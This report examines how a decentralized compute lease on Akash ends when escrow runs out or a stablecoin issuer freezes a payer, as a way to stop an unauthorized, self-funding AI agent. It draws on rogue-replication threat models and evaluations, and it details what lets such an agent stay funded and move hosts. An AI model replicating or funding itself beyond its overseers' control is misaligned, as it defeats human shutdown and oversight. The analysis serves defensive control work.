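# Stablecoin freezes and escrow exhaustion as ways to end a decentralized compute lease

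## Renting compute on a marketplace with no central operator

A decentralized compute marketplace lets people rent computing power from one another without a company in the middle. A blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement, records the terms of each rental and moves the money. The customer pays in advance into an account on the ledger, the machine's owner draws on that account as time passes, and the rental ends when the money runs out.

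That money may start out as a stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer aims to keep worth one dollar. The two best-known issuers, Circle and Tether, can block an address from sending their tokens. Freezing the funds of whoever pays for a program might therefore eventually stop it, even if no machine owner has agreed to remove it. The idea is most relevant when the program is an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) that runs without authorization and pays its own rent.

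### From order to running container

Akash Network, which opened in 2020, is an example of such a marketplace. *Akash Network*, Moore's talk for a Linux conference, describes how it connects people who want to run a container (a program packaged with what it needs to run) with people who want to host one. Overclock Labs created the software and still contributes more to it than anyone else, and holders of Akash's own token, AKT, vote on changes. Neither the company nor the token holders vet customers. Anyone can rent a machine or offer one that meets the minimum, which Moore gives as a single server with eight processor cores and 16 GB of memory.

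Akash Network defines the tenant as the entity that deploys the application, so a tenant could be a person, a company or a piece of software with money to spend. The other party is the host, which Akash calls the "provider".

Tenants and hosts meet in a reverse auction, where hosts compete on price and the tenant picks among them. Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle* describes the steps. The tenant writes a file that lists its containers, the processors, memory and storage they need, and the highest price it will pay. It then submits a deployment to the blockchain with a deposit. This creates an order that stays open for about five minutes. Hosts watch for new orders and bid at or below the tenant's maximum, usually within 30 seconds to two minutes. The tenant can accept any bid, not just the lowest. Accepting one creates the lease, an on-chain agreement that fixes the price and reserves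 the host's hardware. The tenant then sends fuller instructions directly to the host, off the blockchain. The host fetches and starts the containers, typically in 30 to 60 seconds.

Each lease therefore ties a workload to one host. The lease is recorded on a public ledger, along with bids and prices, so an outsider who knows the tenant's address can find the host's address, though this does not reveal the host's name or telephone number. Going from order to running container takes a few minutes, so a tenant that loses one host but still has money can soon be running on another. However, storage sits on the host's machines, and Moore warns that a tenant that switches loses its data.

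The market is still small. Javed's *Q1 2026 Report* (2026) puts total spending on Akash compute since the network began at just over $5 million. In a press release of 2 November, *Akash Announces Migration to Solana* (2026), Akash Network confirmed that it would move to the Solana blockchain over the following 24 months. The current rules for leases and deposits may change with the move.

### Wallets, stablecoins and the escrow account

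A wallet has a secret key, which its owner uses to sign transactions, and a public address, to which others can send tokens. The blockchain checks that a signature is valid but cannot check who or what produced it, so a program that holds a key can do whatever a person with the same key could.

Most tokens fluctuate in price, which makes them awkward for paying rent. A stablecoin avoids this problem because a company sells each token for a dollar and promises to buy it back for the same amount. Circle issues USDC and Tether issues USDT. The issuer keeps some control over tokens it has sold, including the ability to freeze an address.

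Akash used to let tenants pay in USDC, under a scheme called AEP-23. Javed explains that this weakened demand for AKT, and on 23 March 2026 the network switched to having tenants prepay in ACT. Akash Network's *Burn Mint Equilibrium On Akash* describes ACT as a non-transferable compute credit pegged to the US dollar. A tenant gets ACT by destroying ("burning") AKT, or by paying with a credit card, in which case the system buys AKT on the open market and burns it. The balance behind a lease is therefore no longer a token that Circle or Tether issues, although a stablecoin may have paid for it one or two steps earlier. Because the network accepts credit cards, the payer (whoever supplies the money) need not be the tenant or own any cryptocurrency.

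The tenant's deposit goes into an escrow account, an on-chain balance from which the host collects rent. Akash prices leases by the block, the batch of transactions that the chain adds to its ledger about every six seconds. Akash Network explains that transferring tokens at every block would hurt performance and security too much. The chain instead takes the whole deposit out of the tenant's wallet at the start and keeps count of what the tenant owes. The host can withdraw its earnings and the tenant can add money at any time. When the deployment closes, the tenant gets back whatever is unspent.

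A lease's runway, the time it can continue on money already deposited, is the balance divided by the price per unit of time. In one of Akash's worked examples, the host charges 0.01 ACT per block, with one ACT worth roughly one dollar. At 600 blocks an hour, that is 6 ACT an hour, or 144 ACT a day. The minimum deposit of about 5 ACT would last 50 minutes at that price. Moore's figure for a typical rent is far lower, around $0.0004 per block, and at that rate the same deposit would last almost 21 hours. For services that should run indefinitely, Akash recommends a deposit that covers 30 to 90 days.

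### Three ways a lease ends

The tenant can close the lease by signing a transaction, which stops the containers and returns the unspent deposit to the tenant's wallet. An outsider can close it this way only by persuading or compelling whoever controls the tenant's key, or by obtaining the key. There may be no one to persuade if the tenant is an agent acting against its owner's wishes.

The host can also close the lease. Akash's documentation calls this rare, but Moore says either side can cancel a lease at any time, with billing ending after one more block. An older guide, Akash Network's *Akash Provider FAQ and Guide*, says that when the host closes the lease, the application terminates and the charges stop, but the deposit stays in escrow until the tenant closes the deployment. The current documentation says the unspent money returns to the tenant. In both accounts, the tenant keeps the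 unspent money and can use it to rent from another host. An outsider who wants the host to close the lease can ask it to do so or seek a legal order that binds it.

A lease can also end when its escrow account runs out. According to Akash's current documentation, the lease closes automatically when the balance reaches zero, and the containers stop immediately. In Akash's older text, the host "may" close the lease at that point. How much the difference matters depends on the chain's settlement procedure. An outsider cannot empty the account early, because the deposit has already left the tenant's wallet and only the host's rent draws it down. But an outsider can try to prevent the next top-up through a stablecoin issuer, a card company or anyone else the payer's money depends on.

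Escrow exhaustion is the only one of these ways to end a lease that doesn't require the tenant or the host to agree to anything, and this is its only advantage. Its drawback is that the workload keeps running until the deposit runs out. Cutting off funding would end the lease with the 50-minute deposit within the hour, but would leave a workload with a 90-day deposit running for up to three months.

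### AI agents as tenants

The scenario of an AI system that pays for its own machines goes back to the 2024 "rogue replication" threat model from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, cites METR for the view that autonomous replication would let AI systems operate beyond human control and oversight. The review defines autonomous replication as a system's ability to copy itself, spread across computing infrastructure and adapt to obstacles without human help. It argues that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once a system can do this reliably.

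That last step assumes that the system can always find another server. It might break into one, which would involve no lease or payment. If it rents one, the assumption holds only as long as it can fund the escrow account that pays for the lease.

*RepliBench*, a benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests how close models are to being able to replicate themselves. It divides replication into four parts: obtaining resources, copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the developer's systems, installing the copy on new machines, and persisting there for long periods. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. The five frontier models in the original study could rent machines from cloud companies and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled with know-your-customer checks, in which a financial service verifies a client's identity,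 and with setting up agents that keep running.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of 11 of the 20 evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. They did best at obtaining compute and money, the skills a tenant on Akash would need first, and worst at installing themselves on new machines and staying there.

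These scores are poor evidence of how models would perform outside the laboratory. The AI Security Institute tested each component task separately in a sealed environment, using simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible. A model that fails some of the tasks probably cannot replicate, but even one with a perfect score might not succeed, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the Institute's summary of the work. It may still fail when it has to do all the tasks in sequence and unnoticed. As of 2025, the Institute thought success in real conditions unlikely and had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

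A decentralized marketplace may be easier for an agent than the tests suggest in some ways and harder in others. Signing up would be easier, because a tenant with a wallet needs a deposit and a signature to lease on Akash, and identity checks were among the obstacles that stopped the models in *RepliBench*. An agent might still face an identity check earlier, at the exchange where it turns dollars into tokens. The test results are also dated, since they stop at models from 2025. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that frontier agents have attempted self-replication in controlled evaluations, but it also describes what would make this harder outside them: a rogue agent would have to steal or recreate its weights and might need specialized hardware to run them.

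Agents that spend money with their owners' permission are already common enough that developers can find tutorials on building them. Avalanche's *Autonomous AI Agent*, a lesson for developers on its blockchain, explains how to give an agent its own wallet and a limited budget, which it can spend without asking for confirmation. The exchange Coinbase launched wallets for agents on 11 February 2026. *Can AI agents buy crypto*, by the crypto payments company Banxa, says these wallets keep their keys in sealed hardware, so the agent can sign its own transactions and the wallet provider never has the keys. Banxa adds that agents settle overwhelmingly in USDC, because an agent making a four-cent purchase needs a stable price. If that is right, USDC's issuer, Circle, would be the company to ask for a freeze in most cases, though Banxa has a commercial interest in agents' use of crypto.

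The AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI models to financial services. It found that new tools published between December 2024 and July 2025 increasingly allowed models to carry out transactions as well as read data. The institute relied on the publishers' descriptions and did not check that the tools worked. In *Where AI meets blockchain*, an analysis from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, Wu (2026) says that software already executes financial transactions with no human involved and that crypto tokens are already used to buy and sell computing power.

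There is much less evidence of agents renting their own machines. Chainlink's *Autonomous Machine Economies* describes an agent that rents graphics processors from a decentralized network, negotiates the price and streams tokens to the host, but this is a blockchain company's general account of what the technology allows. The closest to a documented case is AkashGuard, which took third place at a hackathon that Akash co-hosted in San Francisco in February 2026. As Javed describes it, the agent checks a set of running services every 30 seconds and uses a language model to diagnose failures. When its confidence exceeds 70%, it closes the faulty deployment, opens a new one, accepts a host's bid and waits until the replacement is live, all without human approval.

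AkashGuard's makers authorized it, and Javed does not say whose money paid for the leases. AkashGuard therefore shows that software can do a tenant's work, from closing one lease to signing the next, but leaves open whether an agent could earn or otherwise obtain the rent. No account has surfaced from 2025 or 2026 of an agent that paid for its own machines without authorization. Such an agent remains hypothetical, combining abilities that researchers and developers have demonstrated separately.

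AkashGuard also illustrates the trouble with relying on hosts. An agent built to replace failed deployments would treat a host's refusal as another failure and move to a new host within minutes, and whoever wanted it stopped would have to start again with that host. A shortage of money would affect the agent on any host, but only after the time already funded had run out, and only if no other money arrived in the meantime. The question is therefore whether cutting off the payer's money stops a workload more reliably than asking the host to end the lease.

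## How a lease ends when its escrow runs out

Akash's chain calculates what a tenant owes only when an action requires an up-to-date balance, so a lease can stay open after its money has run out. How long a workload keeps running after its funding is cut therefore depends on both the size of the deposit and how often the chain does this calculation.

### Settling the account

The chain's escrow software holds the tenant's deposit in an escrow account. For each lease, it adds a record that Akash Network's older documentation calls a payment. The record contains the host's address, the rent per block, the amount reserved for the host and the amount the host has already withdrawn. The chain opens a payment only if the account holds enough to cover at least one block's rent.

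One escrow account can fund several leases. In Akash Network's example, a deployment has a front end and a back end, which may run on different hosts at different prices. Both leases draw on the same deposit, so both end if it runs out.

Settlement is the calculation that brings the account up to date. The older documentation gives these steps:

1. It finds the block rate, the total that the account owes for each block.
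2. It counts the blocks since the last settlement.
3. It works out how many of those blocks the balance can pay for in full.
4. It credits the hosts for those blocks.
5. If the balance covers fewer blocks than have passed, it divides what is left among the hosts in proportion to their rates, shares out any indivisible remainder as evenly as possible, and marks the account and all its payments OVERDRAWN.

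The escrow software holds credited money until the host withdraws it. Withdrawing money, opening a payment and closing a payment each begin with a settlement.

The fifth step checks whether the account owes more than it holds. An account with exactly enough money stays open with a balance of zero until a later settlement, when it owes for another block. Akash Network currently describes the lease as closing automatically when the balance reaches zero, which leaves out this delay.

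Once the account is overdrawn, the chain closes the leases too. In January, Akash developer vertex451 (2026) submitted a code change that shows the sequence. When an escrow account closes, a routine checks whether it was overdrawn. If it was, the routine marks the deployment's group of containers as short of funds, and each of the group's leases closes in the state "insufficient_funds". The change also fixed a bug that had made the chain record the reason for such closures as "invalid". With the correct reason on the ledger, an outsider who has tried to cut off a tenant's money can check whether a lease ended for lack of funds or because someone closed it.

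### Calculating the runway

The number of blocks a lease can run for is its escrow balance divided by its price per block. Suppose a host charges $1.50 an hour for a machine with a graphics processor. At 600 blocks an hour, that is $0.0025 a block. A deposit of $360 pays for 144,000 blocks, which is 240 hours or 10 days. *Akash Cloud Provider Build With Helm Charts*, an older Akash Network guide for hosts, includes a sample configuration that prices an A100, one of Nvidia's data-centre processors, at $120 a month. At that price, $360 would pay for three months of the processor alone.

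An outsider can do the same sum from the public ledger, with one correction. The chain stores the balance as it stood at the last settlement, along with the number of that block, so anyone reading it later has to subtract the blocks that have passed since:

runway now = stored balance ÷ block rate − blocks since the last settlement

If the ledger shows $180 for the lease above and the last settlement was six hours ago, the stored balance covers 72,000 blocks, but the tenant has already used 3,600 of them. The remaining 68,400 blocks will last about four days and 18 hours. This duration is an estimate because the tenant pays by the block and the six-second interval is approximate. If blocks took 6.1 seconds, the 10-day deposit would last about four hours longer.

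The time a tenant needs a machine doesn't reliably indicate how much the tenant has deposited, because Akash Network advises tenants to add 50 to 100% to their estimates. In its example, a seven-day deployment at 144 ACT a day needs 1,008 ACT, and the tenant deposits about 1,500. If the tenant's wallet lost access to money on the first day, the workload could still run for the full week and another three days.

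### When settlement comes too late

The fifth step matters most when the chain settles an account long after its balance has run out. For example, a deployment might have two leases, one for a graphics processor at 2,500 millionths of an ACT per block and one for a web server at 1,000 millionths. The account holds 1 ACT at one settlement, and the next settlement comes 7,200 blocks (12 hours) later. The balance covers both leases for 285 full blocks, with 2,500 millionths of an ACT left over.

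| Millionths of an ACT | Graphics processor | Web server | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent per block | 2,500 | 1,000 | 3,500 |
| Rent for 7,200 blocks | 18,000,000 | 7,200,000 | 25,200,000 |
| Credit for 285 full blocks | 712,500 | 285,000 | 997,500 |
| Share of the remaining 2,500 | 1,785 | 714 | 2,499 |

Rounding leaves one millionth of an ACT, which goes to one of the two hosts. Together, the hosts receive 1 ACT for work worth 25.2 ACT. The money covers less than half an hour, and both workloads run unpaid for the other eleven and a half hours.

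The test output that vertex451 published with the January change shows a more extreme case. The test lease cost about 1.03 AKT per block, far above a normal rent, presumably to make the account run out. The host received only 0.5 AKT, less than the price of one block, yet the lease stayed open for 121 blocks, or about 12 minutes at the usual pace. The chain recorded the other 124.3 AKT as "unsettled". Under the rule in Akash's older documentation, an account must hold enough for one block, so this lease should not have opened. The software may have changed since then, or the test may have bypassed the rule. A developer's test can't establish how long the delay usually lasts, but this one confirms that as of January 2026 a lease could stay open well after its money ran out.

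### Who acts when the money runs out

On Akash, the host's software can cause a lease to close simply by collecting the rent. When it sends a withdrawal, the chain settles the account and closes the lease if the account is overdrawn. Akash's older documentation says the host "may" close a lease when the escrow balance reaches zero, which suggests that someone has to make a decision, but the lease can close this way even if the host doesn't want the workload gone. The host does choose how often its software withdraws, and while the tenant does nothing, these withdrawals are the only regular event that brings the account up to date.

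The default period is 24 hours in Akash Network's *Provider Service*, a walk-through of the host program's code, but one hour in Akash's Helm charts, which are ready-made installation packages for hosts. The sample configuration in the guide to the charts sets the period to 12 hours, so a host that copies it gets neither default. Akash Network warns there that with a 12-hour period a deployment could use up its escrow in an hour and "essentially operate for free in the interim". Both guides predate the switch to ACT, and the defaults may have changed since.

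A host charging $1.50 an hour can lose at most $1.50 between withdrawals if it withdraws every hour, $18 if every 12 hours and $36 if every 24. More frequent withdrawals limit the loss, but each one costs a transaction fee. Akash Network notes that the fees could exceed the profit for a host with mostly small workloads. Hosts of cheap workloads thus have a reason to withdraw less often, and a given deposit already lasts longest on those workloads.

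The host software also has a timer for checking whether a lease still has funds, separate from its withdrawal timer, according to its code listing on pkg.go.dev, a documentation site for the Go programming language. If a failed check prompts a withdrawal at once, the unpaid period could be much shorter than the withdrawal interval. In *feat* (2026), a draft change by vertex451 from April, the part of the program that checks balances also contained the function that starts a withdrawal, which is some sign that this happens. vertex451 tested the change with both timers set to one minute, which shows that a host can choose a very short interval but not that hosts usually do.

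Withdrawals take place only while the host's program is online. In the same test, vertex451 created ten leases, stopped the program for a minute and restarted it, and the overdue withdrawals then went through in batches. The containers can keep running while the program is down, because a separate system called Kubernetes runs them. A long outage could therefore extend a workload's unpaid time beyond the withdrawal period.

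If the host's program is working and nobody adds money, the longest a lease should last is:

time until closure = runway + withdrawal period

Even a 24-hour withdrawal period extends the lease with the 10-day deposit to 11 days at most, but the delay matters much more for small deposits. If the host withdraws once a day, the minimum deposit, which pays for only 50 minutes at Akash's example price, could keep a workload running for most of a day.

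### After the lease has closed

Adding money does not revive an Akash lease once it enters the "insufficient_funds" state. According to Akash Network's *Providers & Leases*, the containers have stopped, the lease remains on record but is inactive, and the tenant needs a new deployment to restart the workload. The tenant therefore has to go through the auction again, which takes a few minutes if it has the funds.

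When a lease closes on the ledger, the host's software still has to notice the closure and remove the workload from the host's machines, and this sometimes fails. Akash Network's *Lease Management* tells hosts to compare the chain's list of active leases with what their machines are running, partly to find closed leases that still take up resources. If a workload remains, it tells them to read the logs, identify the fault, and then restart their software. Exhaustion can thus end a lease without the host's consent, but a host that wanted to keep the workload running could do so at its own expense, or for payment outside Akash.

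In most cases, though, running out of money does seem to stop workloads. Akash Network's *Escrow Balance Alerts in Akash Console* lists leases ending unexpectedly because of empty escrow accounts among users' main problems. In *Automatic Escrow Top-Up*, Murty recalls that in Akash's early days an application whose escrow ran out "went dark, often without warning". These customers had wanted to stay online, so their complaints are better evidence that exhaustion stops workloads than any description of the procedure. The complaints don't show how long each workload ran unpaid before it stopped.

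Tenants have often not known why their applications stopped. Akash Network's *Lease Termination Reasons* (2024) notes that most of them blamed the host, even when the cause was a lack of funds or a fault in their own container. In June 2026, Akash finished work on showing tenants the reason. If the reason is a lack of funds, a tenant that reads it, whether a person or a program, can tell that it needs more money and that changing hosts would not help.

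Data that exists only on the host's machines probably does not survive. Akash Network's *Resource Reclamation* warns that when a host closes a lease immediately, the workload stops without notice, which can cause data loss and downtime. Exhaustion also stops the containers abruptly. The host then clears the workload's resources, and Akash Network's instructions for hosts include checking that they are gone. A workload can restart from files it has copied elsewhere, but without a copy it would have to start from scratch.

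When a tenant's escrow runs out, the settlement procedure gives the last fraction of the balance to the hosts, so the tenant has nothing to reclaim, unlike one that closes its deployment early. It must therefore fund any replacement lease with money from outside that escrow account.

### Topping up by hand and from other wallets

A tenant can make the escrow last longer by adding money at any time before closure. A tenant using its own wallet can do this with a command or through a web interface. Each deposit extends the time left by the number of blocks it covers, which is the amount divided by the price per block. At $1.50 an hour, another $36 buys a day. The chain sends no warning when money is running low, so the tenant must track the balance. Akash Console, the network's web interface for tenants, can email an alert, but only if the user has set one up.

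A person may forget to top up the escrow, but software that already checks its own services can just as easily read the balance and send a deposit when the remaining funds will last less than a set number of hours. It would need a signing key and a supply of tokens, which an agent renting by itself must have anyway. If Akash has paused the creation of new ACT, the tenant can top up with AKT instead.

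The escrow money need not come from the tenant's wallet. Akash Network's *Authorized Spend* describes how one wallet can manage a deployment while another funds it. The owner of the funding wallet authorizes the deposits, and can supply the initial deposit and add more while the deployment is running. The managing wallet needs only a little AKT for transaction fees. An outsider looking for who funds a workload might therefore find the tenant's wallet almost empty and have to trace the deposits back to the payer's wallet.

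A later upgrade let one escrow account hold money from several depositors. Akash published the proposal as AEP-77, though it is listed as AEP-75 in the upgrade notes. In Akash Network's *Multi-depositor escrow account*, each deposit can come from the depositor's own balance or from a grant, which is permission to deposit another wallet's money. A grant can cover deployments, bids or both. Depositors can add to an existing account with a new type of transaction.

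For a lease with several depositors, the runway is their combined deposits divided by the block rate. If three payers each deposit $120 for the $1.50-an-hour lease, it runs for 10 days. If one of them can't add more, the money already in the account still pays for those 10 days, and either of the other two can extend the lease. An unused grant adds nothing to the runway until someone deposits it, because the money is still in the grantor's wallet. If the grantor loses access to its funds, that money may never reach the lease.

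### Automatic funding through Console

Akash has also automated top-ups for tenants whose wallets Console manages. Akash Network's *Automatic Escrow Top Up* proposed a program that would find deployments with low balances and add money from those wallets. The early version Murty describes was for people who paid by credit card, and they had to switch it on for each deployment.

Console now refills the escrow of every deployment it manages, as Akash Network's *How Funding Works* explains. The user buys credits in dollars by card or redeems a coupon, and new users get some free credits without giving a card. Console converts the credits to ACT in the background. It splits the user's balance into available credits and escrow, keeps roughly two days' cost in escrow for each deployment, and refills that from the available credits as the deployment uses it up. Users cannot choose the size of the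 deposit, and Akash can change the exact target.

The lease at $1.50 an hour costs $36 a day, so Console would keep about $72 in its escrow account. If the user has $360 in total, the other $288 stays available. If the user's card stopped working, the workload could still run for nearly 10 days, because Console would keep moving credits into escrow. It might not run for the full 10 because Console holds back some of the available balance so that the user can start new deployments. The workload would be limited to the two days in escrow only if the refills stopped as well. An outsider who reads only the escrow balance on the chain would underestimate how long a Console workload can continue, because that balance does not include the credits the user has in Console's own accounts.

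An optional feature called Auto Top-Up charges the user's card before the credits run out. In one mode, it charges a fixed sum whenever the available balance falls to a limit the user chooses. If that limit were $50 and the card failed, $50 of credits and $72 in escrow would keep the example workload running for about three days and nine hours, or somewhat less after Console's reserve. In the other mode, Console checks once a day and charges enough to cover the coming week. If the card failed just after such a charge, the credits would last about a week.

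Automatic funding makes accidental exhaustion less likely, but it can also make a deliberate cut-off faster. A tenant that uses its own wallet and follows Akash's advice for long-running services has 30 to 90 days of rent in escrow, which anyone who later blocks the payer cannot touch. A Console user who relies on frequent card charges may have only a few days' rent in escrow and credits combined.

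None of this requires a person to be present. Akash Network's *Getting Started* says programs that use Console's API, the interface through which software sends it requests, get the same automatic funding. They can create a deployment without a deposit and keep it running without asking for a top-up. In a team account, the money comes from the team's balance. An agent with access to such an account could therefore keep a machine without holding any cryptocurrency, as long as the account's owner kept paying.

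The owner can set a time limit when creating a deployment, after which Console closes it and returns the unused credits. This stops a workload on a known date even if money remains. However, anyone with permission to change the deployment's settings can extend or remove the limit, so it would not restrain an agent with that permission. Without a limit, a Console deployment runs until someone closes it or the credits run out. If the credits run out, the deployment keeps running on the money in its escrow account, and adding credits before it closes is enough to keep it running.

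## What a freeze does and who can order one

To freeze a payer's wallet, a stablecoin issuer changes an entry in its token's smart contract, the program on the blockchain that records balances and carries out transfers. The contract then rejects certain transfers involving the wallet's address. Tether's contract blocks fewer kinds of transfer than Circle's, but Tether will freeze a wallet on weaker grounds. An outsider trying to cut off a tenant's money therefore needs to know which token the payer holds.

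### Freezing USDT

Tether's contract on Ethereum dates from November 2017. According to rya-sge's *Tether USDT smart contract* (2025), the contract has three freeze functions, which only its owner can call. `addBlackList` marks an address as frozen, and `removeBlackList` clears the mark. `destroyBlackFunds` works only on a frozen address, setting its balance to zero and reducing the total supply of USDT by the amount removed.

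The contract's two transfer functions enforce a freeze by checking for the mark, according to the source code on Alchemy, a platform for blockchain developers. `transfer`, which holders use to send their own tokens, fails if the holder's address has the mark. `transferFrom`, which lets one address move tokens out of another that has given it an allowance, fails if the address the tokens would leave has the mark. Neither function checks the recipient, so a frozen address can still receive USDT but can't send it.

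`transferFrom` also doesn't check whether the address that calls it is frozen. Suppose a payer gives a tenant's wallet an allowance of 1,000 USDT, and Tether then freezes the tenant's wallet but not the payer's. Under this code, the tenant can still spend the payer's 1,000 USDT. Tether would have to freeze the payer's wallet to prevent that.

A frozen address can still receive USDT, although published descriptions disagree about this. BlockSec, a blockchain security company, wrote in a review of Tether's 2025 freezes that a frozen address can neither send nor receive. BlockSec's later guide, *USDT Blacklist 2026* (2026), says that on Ethereum incoming tokens still arrive and then get stuck. The code and the payments on the ledger support the later account. *The Tether Freeze Regime* (2026), an investigation by the blockchain data company Bitquery, found that $918 million had reached addresses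 after Tether froze them. About $763 million of this arrived on the Tron blockchain, so frozen addresses can receive USDT there too. According to Bitquery, the senders had no warning because their wallets showed the transfers as confirmed.

### Freezing USDC

Circle's contract freezes an address with `blacklist` and unfreezes it with `unBlacklist`. According to the design document that Circle publishes with the code, a frozen address can't send USDC, receive it or call `transferFrom`. A frozen tenant therefore could not use `transferFrom` to spend an unfrozen payer's USDC, as it could with an allowance in USDT.

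Circle's *FiatToken V2.2* (2023), the source code for a version of the contract, stores each address's balance in a 256-bit number. The highest bit records whether Circle has frozen the address, and the other 255 hold the balance. The function that updates balances fails if the highest bit is set, so no transfer can add to or subtract from a frozen balance.

Circle's code also has no equivalent of `destroyBlackFunds`. Only approved "minters" can destroy USDC, and they can destroy only tokens they own. BlockSec's 2026 guide says Circle has "equivalent blacklist and burn functions", but Circle's own document contradicts this.

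The difference has led to a court case in Wisconsin. COIN360 reports that a county court ordered Circle in August 2025 to freeze tokens that investigators had traced to a wallet, and Circle did so. In December, a judge ordered it to destroy the tokens and issue the same amount to the county sheriff's office. Circle refused, and prosecutors charged it with a misdemeanor. Circle moved to dismiss the case, arguing that it has "no ability to invalidate and reissue such USDC" once the tokens are in someone else's wallet, according to Unchained's *Circle fights to dismiss Wisconsin contempt case over frozen USDC*. That matches the current code, but under the design document Circle can also upgrade the contract, so it could presumably add the function.

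A freeze is enough to stop a payer from using tokens, although destroying them matters to victims who want their money back. A freeze can also be temporary. According to BlockSec, Tether froze 33.4 million USDT in 2021 after a theft from Poly Network, a service for moving tokens between blockchains. Tether lifted the freeze 15 days later, once the thief had returned all the other stolen assets.

A freeze by either company doesn't affect the rest of the wallet, so its owner can still sign transactions and spend other tokens, such as AKT. Tether also keeps separate lists for Ethereum and Tron, so freezing an address on one has no effect on the other. If a payer holds USDT on both chains and some USDC, blocking all of it would take three freezes by two companies.

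### Payers, hosts and refunds

On Akash, which now uses ACT, a freeze can stop a payer from using stablecoins to buy AKT but can't block payments within a lease. On a marketplace where the deposit, rent and refund are all in a stablecoin, the effect would depend on whose address the issuer froze and which token the lease used.

| Frozen address | Lease in USDT | Lease in USDC |
|---|---|---|
| Payer's wallet | The payer can't add money. Transfers to the wallet arrive and get stuck. | The payer can't add money. Transfers to the wallet fail. |
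| Host's earnings address | Rent arrives, but the host can't spend it. | Rent payments fail. |
| Wallet of a tenant owed a refund | The refund arrives, but the tenant can't spend it. | The refund fails, and the money stays where it was. |

Freezing the payer's wallet has the most direct effect, because it stops the next top-up without affecting anyone else. Supporters can't route stablecoins through the frozen wallet either, because they would lose the use of any USDT they sent to it, but they could still pay into the lease from another wallet.

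Freezing the host's earnings address would give the host a reason to close the lease, since it could no longer use the rent, but would not itself cut off the tenant. The host might switch to a new address instead. In the meantime, the freeze would affect the rent from all the host's other tenants. If the lease used USDC, the outcome would also depend on how the marketplace's software handled a failed payment.

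When a host closes a lease early, the tenant can normally use the refund to rent elsewhere. If the issuer has frozen the tenant's wallet, the tenant can't spend the refund in either token. A USDC freeze could also have the unwanted effect of keeping the lease open. If a marketplace closes the lease and pays the refund in one blockchain transaction, a failed refund to the frozen wallet would usually make the whole transaction fail. Developers can avoid this by separating the two steps.

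### Who holds the key

Sources also seem to disagree on who controls Tether's freezes. Bitquery writes of "a single key that Tether holds", while BlockSec says that only Tether's multisig can freeze an address. A multisig is a wallet whose transactions need signatures from several key holders.

The difference arises because the USDT contract stores one owner address and checks only that calls to the freeze functions come from it, not how many people control it. BlockSec's walk-through of the code identifies the owner as Tether's operational multisig. If so, Bitquery is right that the token contract requires only one approval, but several people must sign to give it. On Tron, one signer submits the freeze and a second confirms it, so the planned freeze is public before it takes effect.

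Circle's contract lets a separate role, the "blacklister", order freezes. The contract's owner can reassign this role to another address. Separating the two roles limits the damage from a stolen key, but Circle controls both.

Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, classify both companies' freezes as powers of a "signer set", a fixed group of key holders, rather than powers that belong to an appointed council or require a vote. In their account, concentrating authority speeds up the response but makes those in charge seem to act more at their own discretion.

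No court or government agency holds a key to either contract. A judge can order the company to freeze an address, but the company's staff still have to sign the transaction. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) observes that even then, the freeze is an ordinary transaction, and the target's own transfer can be processed before it.

### What prompts a freeze

Tether's legal terms allow it to freeze tokens where the law requires this or "where Tether deems it prudent", according to BlockSec's *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk and Treasury Security Management Whitepaper*. *Circle Explains Why It Didn’t Freeze Stolen USDC* (Okoth, 2026) quotes Circle's chief strategy officer, Dante Disparte, as saying that Circle's power to freeze is "exercised only when we are legally compelled by an appropriate authority, through lawful process". He published that statement in April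 2026, after critics accused Circle of standing by while thieves moved USDC from Drift, a trading platform.

A Circle Mint account lets a business redeem USDC for dollars. Under Circle's terms, a business that transacts with a blocked address can also lose both the account and the dollars, according to Stablecoin Insider's *How to check USDC blacklist status*. An exchange with such an account would have a reason to turn away a frozen payer altogether.

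**Sanctions.** The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that runs sanctions, publishes a list of sanctioned people and organisations that can include their blockchain addresses. Tether's policy since December 2023 has been to freeze listed addresses. Bitquery found that by August 2026 Tether had frozen all 180 listed addresses on Ethereum and Tron. When the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where tokens came from, in August 2022, Circle blocked Tornado Cash addresses but Tether was less willing to act. Schwartz (2022), in *Tether ignores Treasury’s sanction of Tornado Cash*, reported that Tether thought freezing some of the accounts could be "reckless".

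Circle can act quickly once it has a court order. *Circle Blacklists Zama cUSDC After Court Order Freezes Ethereum Funds* (Islam, 2026) describes a temporary restraining order that a US district judge issued on 29 May 2026. Circle froze Zama's cUSDC contract at 01:08 UTC the next day, along with about 12.6 million USDC belonging to all its depositors.

Requiring a court order does not ensure that a freeze targets the right wallets. In a sealed civil case in New York, Circle froze 16 wallets belonging to unrelated businesses and later unfroze one wallet, according to The Block's *Circle unfreezes one of 16 blacklisted USDC wallets following backlash*. ZachXBT, an independent investigator, said the case gave no basis for freezing these wallets and criticised Circle for leaving the decision to "literally any random federal judge".

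**Requests from law enforcement.** Tether does not require a court order. According to BlockSec, it accepts a verified request that cites legal grounds, and in urgent cases it has acted on an informal email with the formal documents to follow. Circle is stricter. *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, reports that New York prosecutors complained to US senators about Circle turning down requests that came without a court order. The article notes that USDC can change hands in seconds, far less time than it takes to get one.

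**The issuer's own decision.** Tether also acts on its own analysis of transactions without waiting for a request, according to *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal. It is unclear how often this happens, because Tether doesn't publish a reason for each freeze. BlockSec's review of 2025 called law enforcement requests the most common route, but its 2026 guide says that Tether's own monitoring accounts for the largest share of frozen addresses. The 2026 guide bases this on Tether having frozen far more addresses than the published number of official requests. This is weak evidence, since one request can name many addresses.

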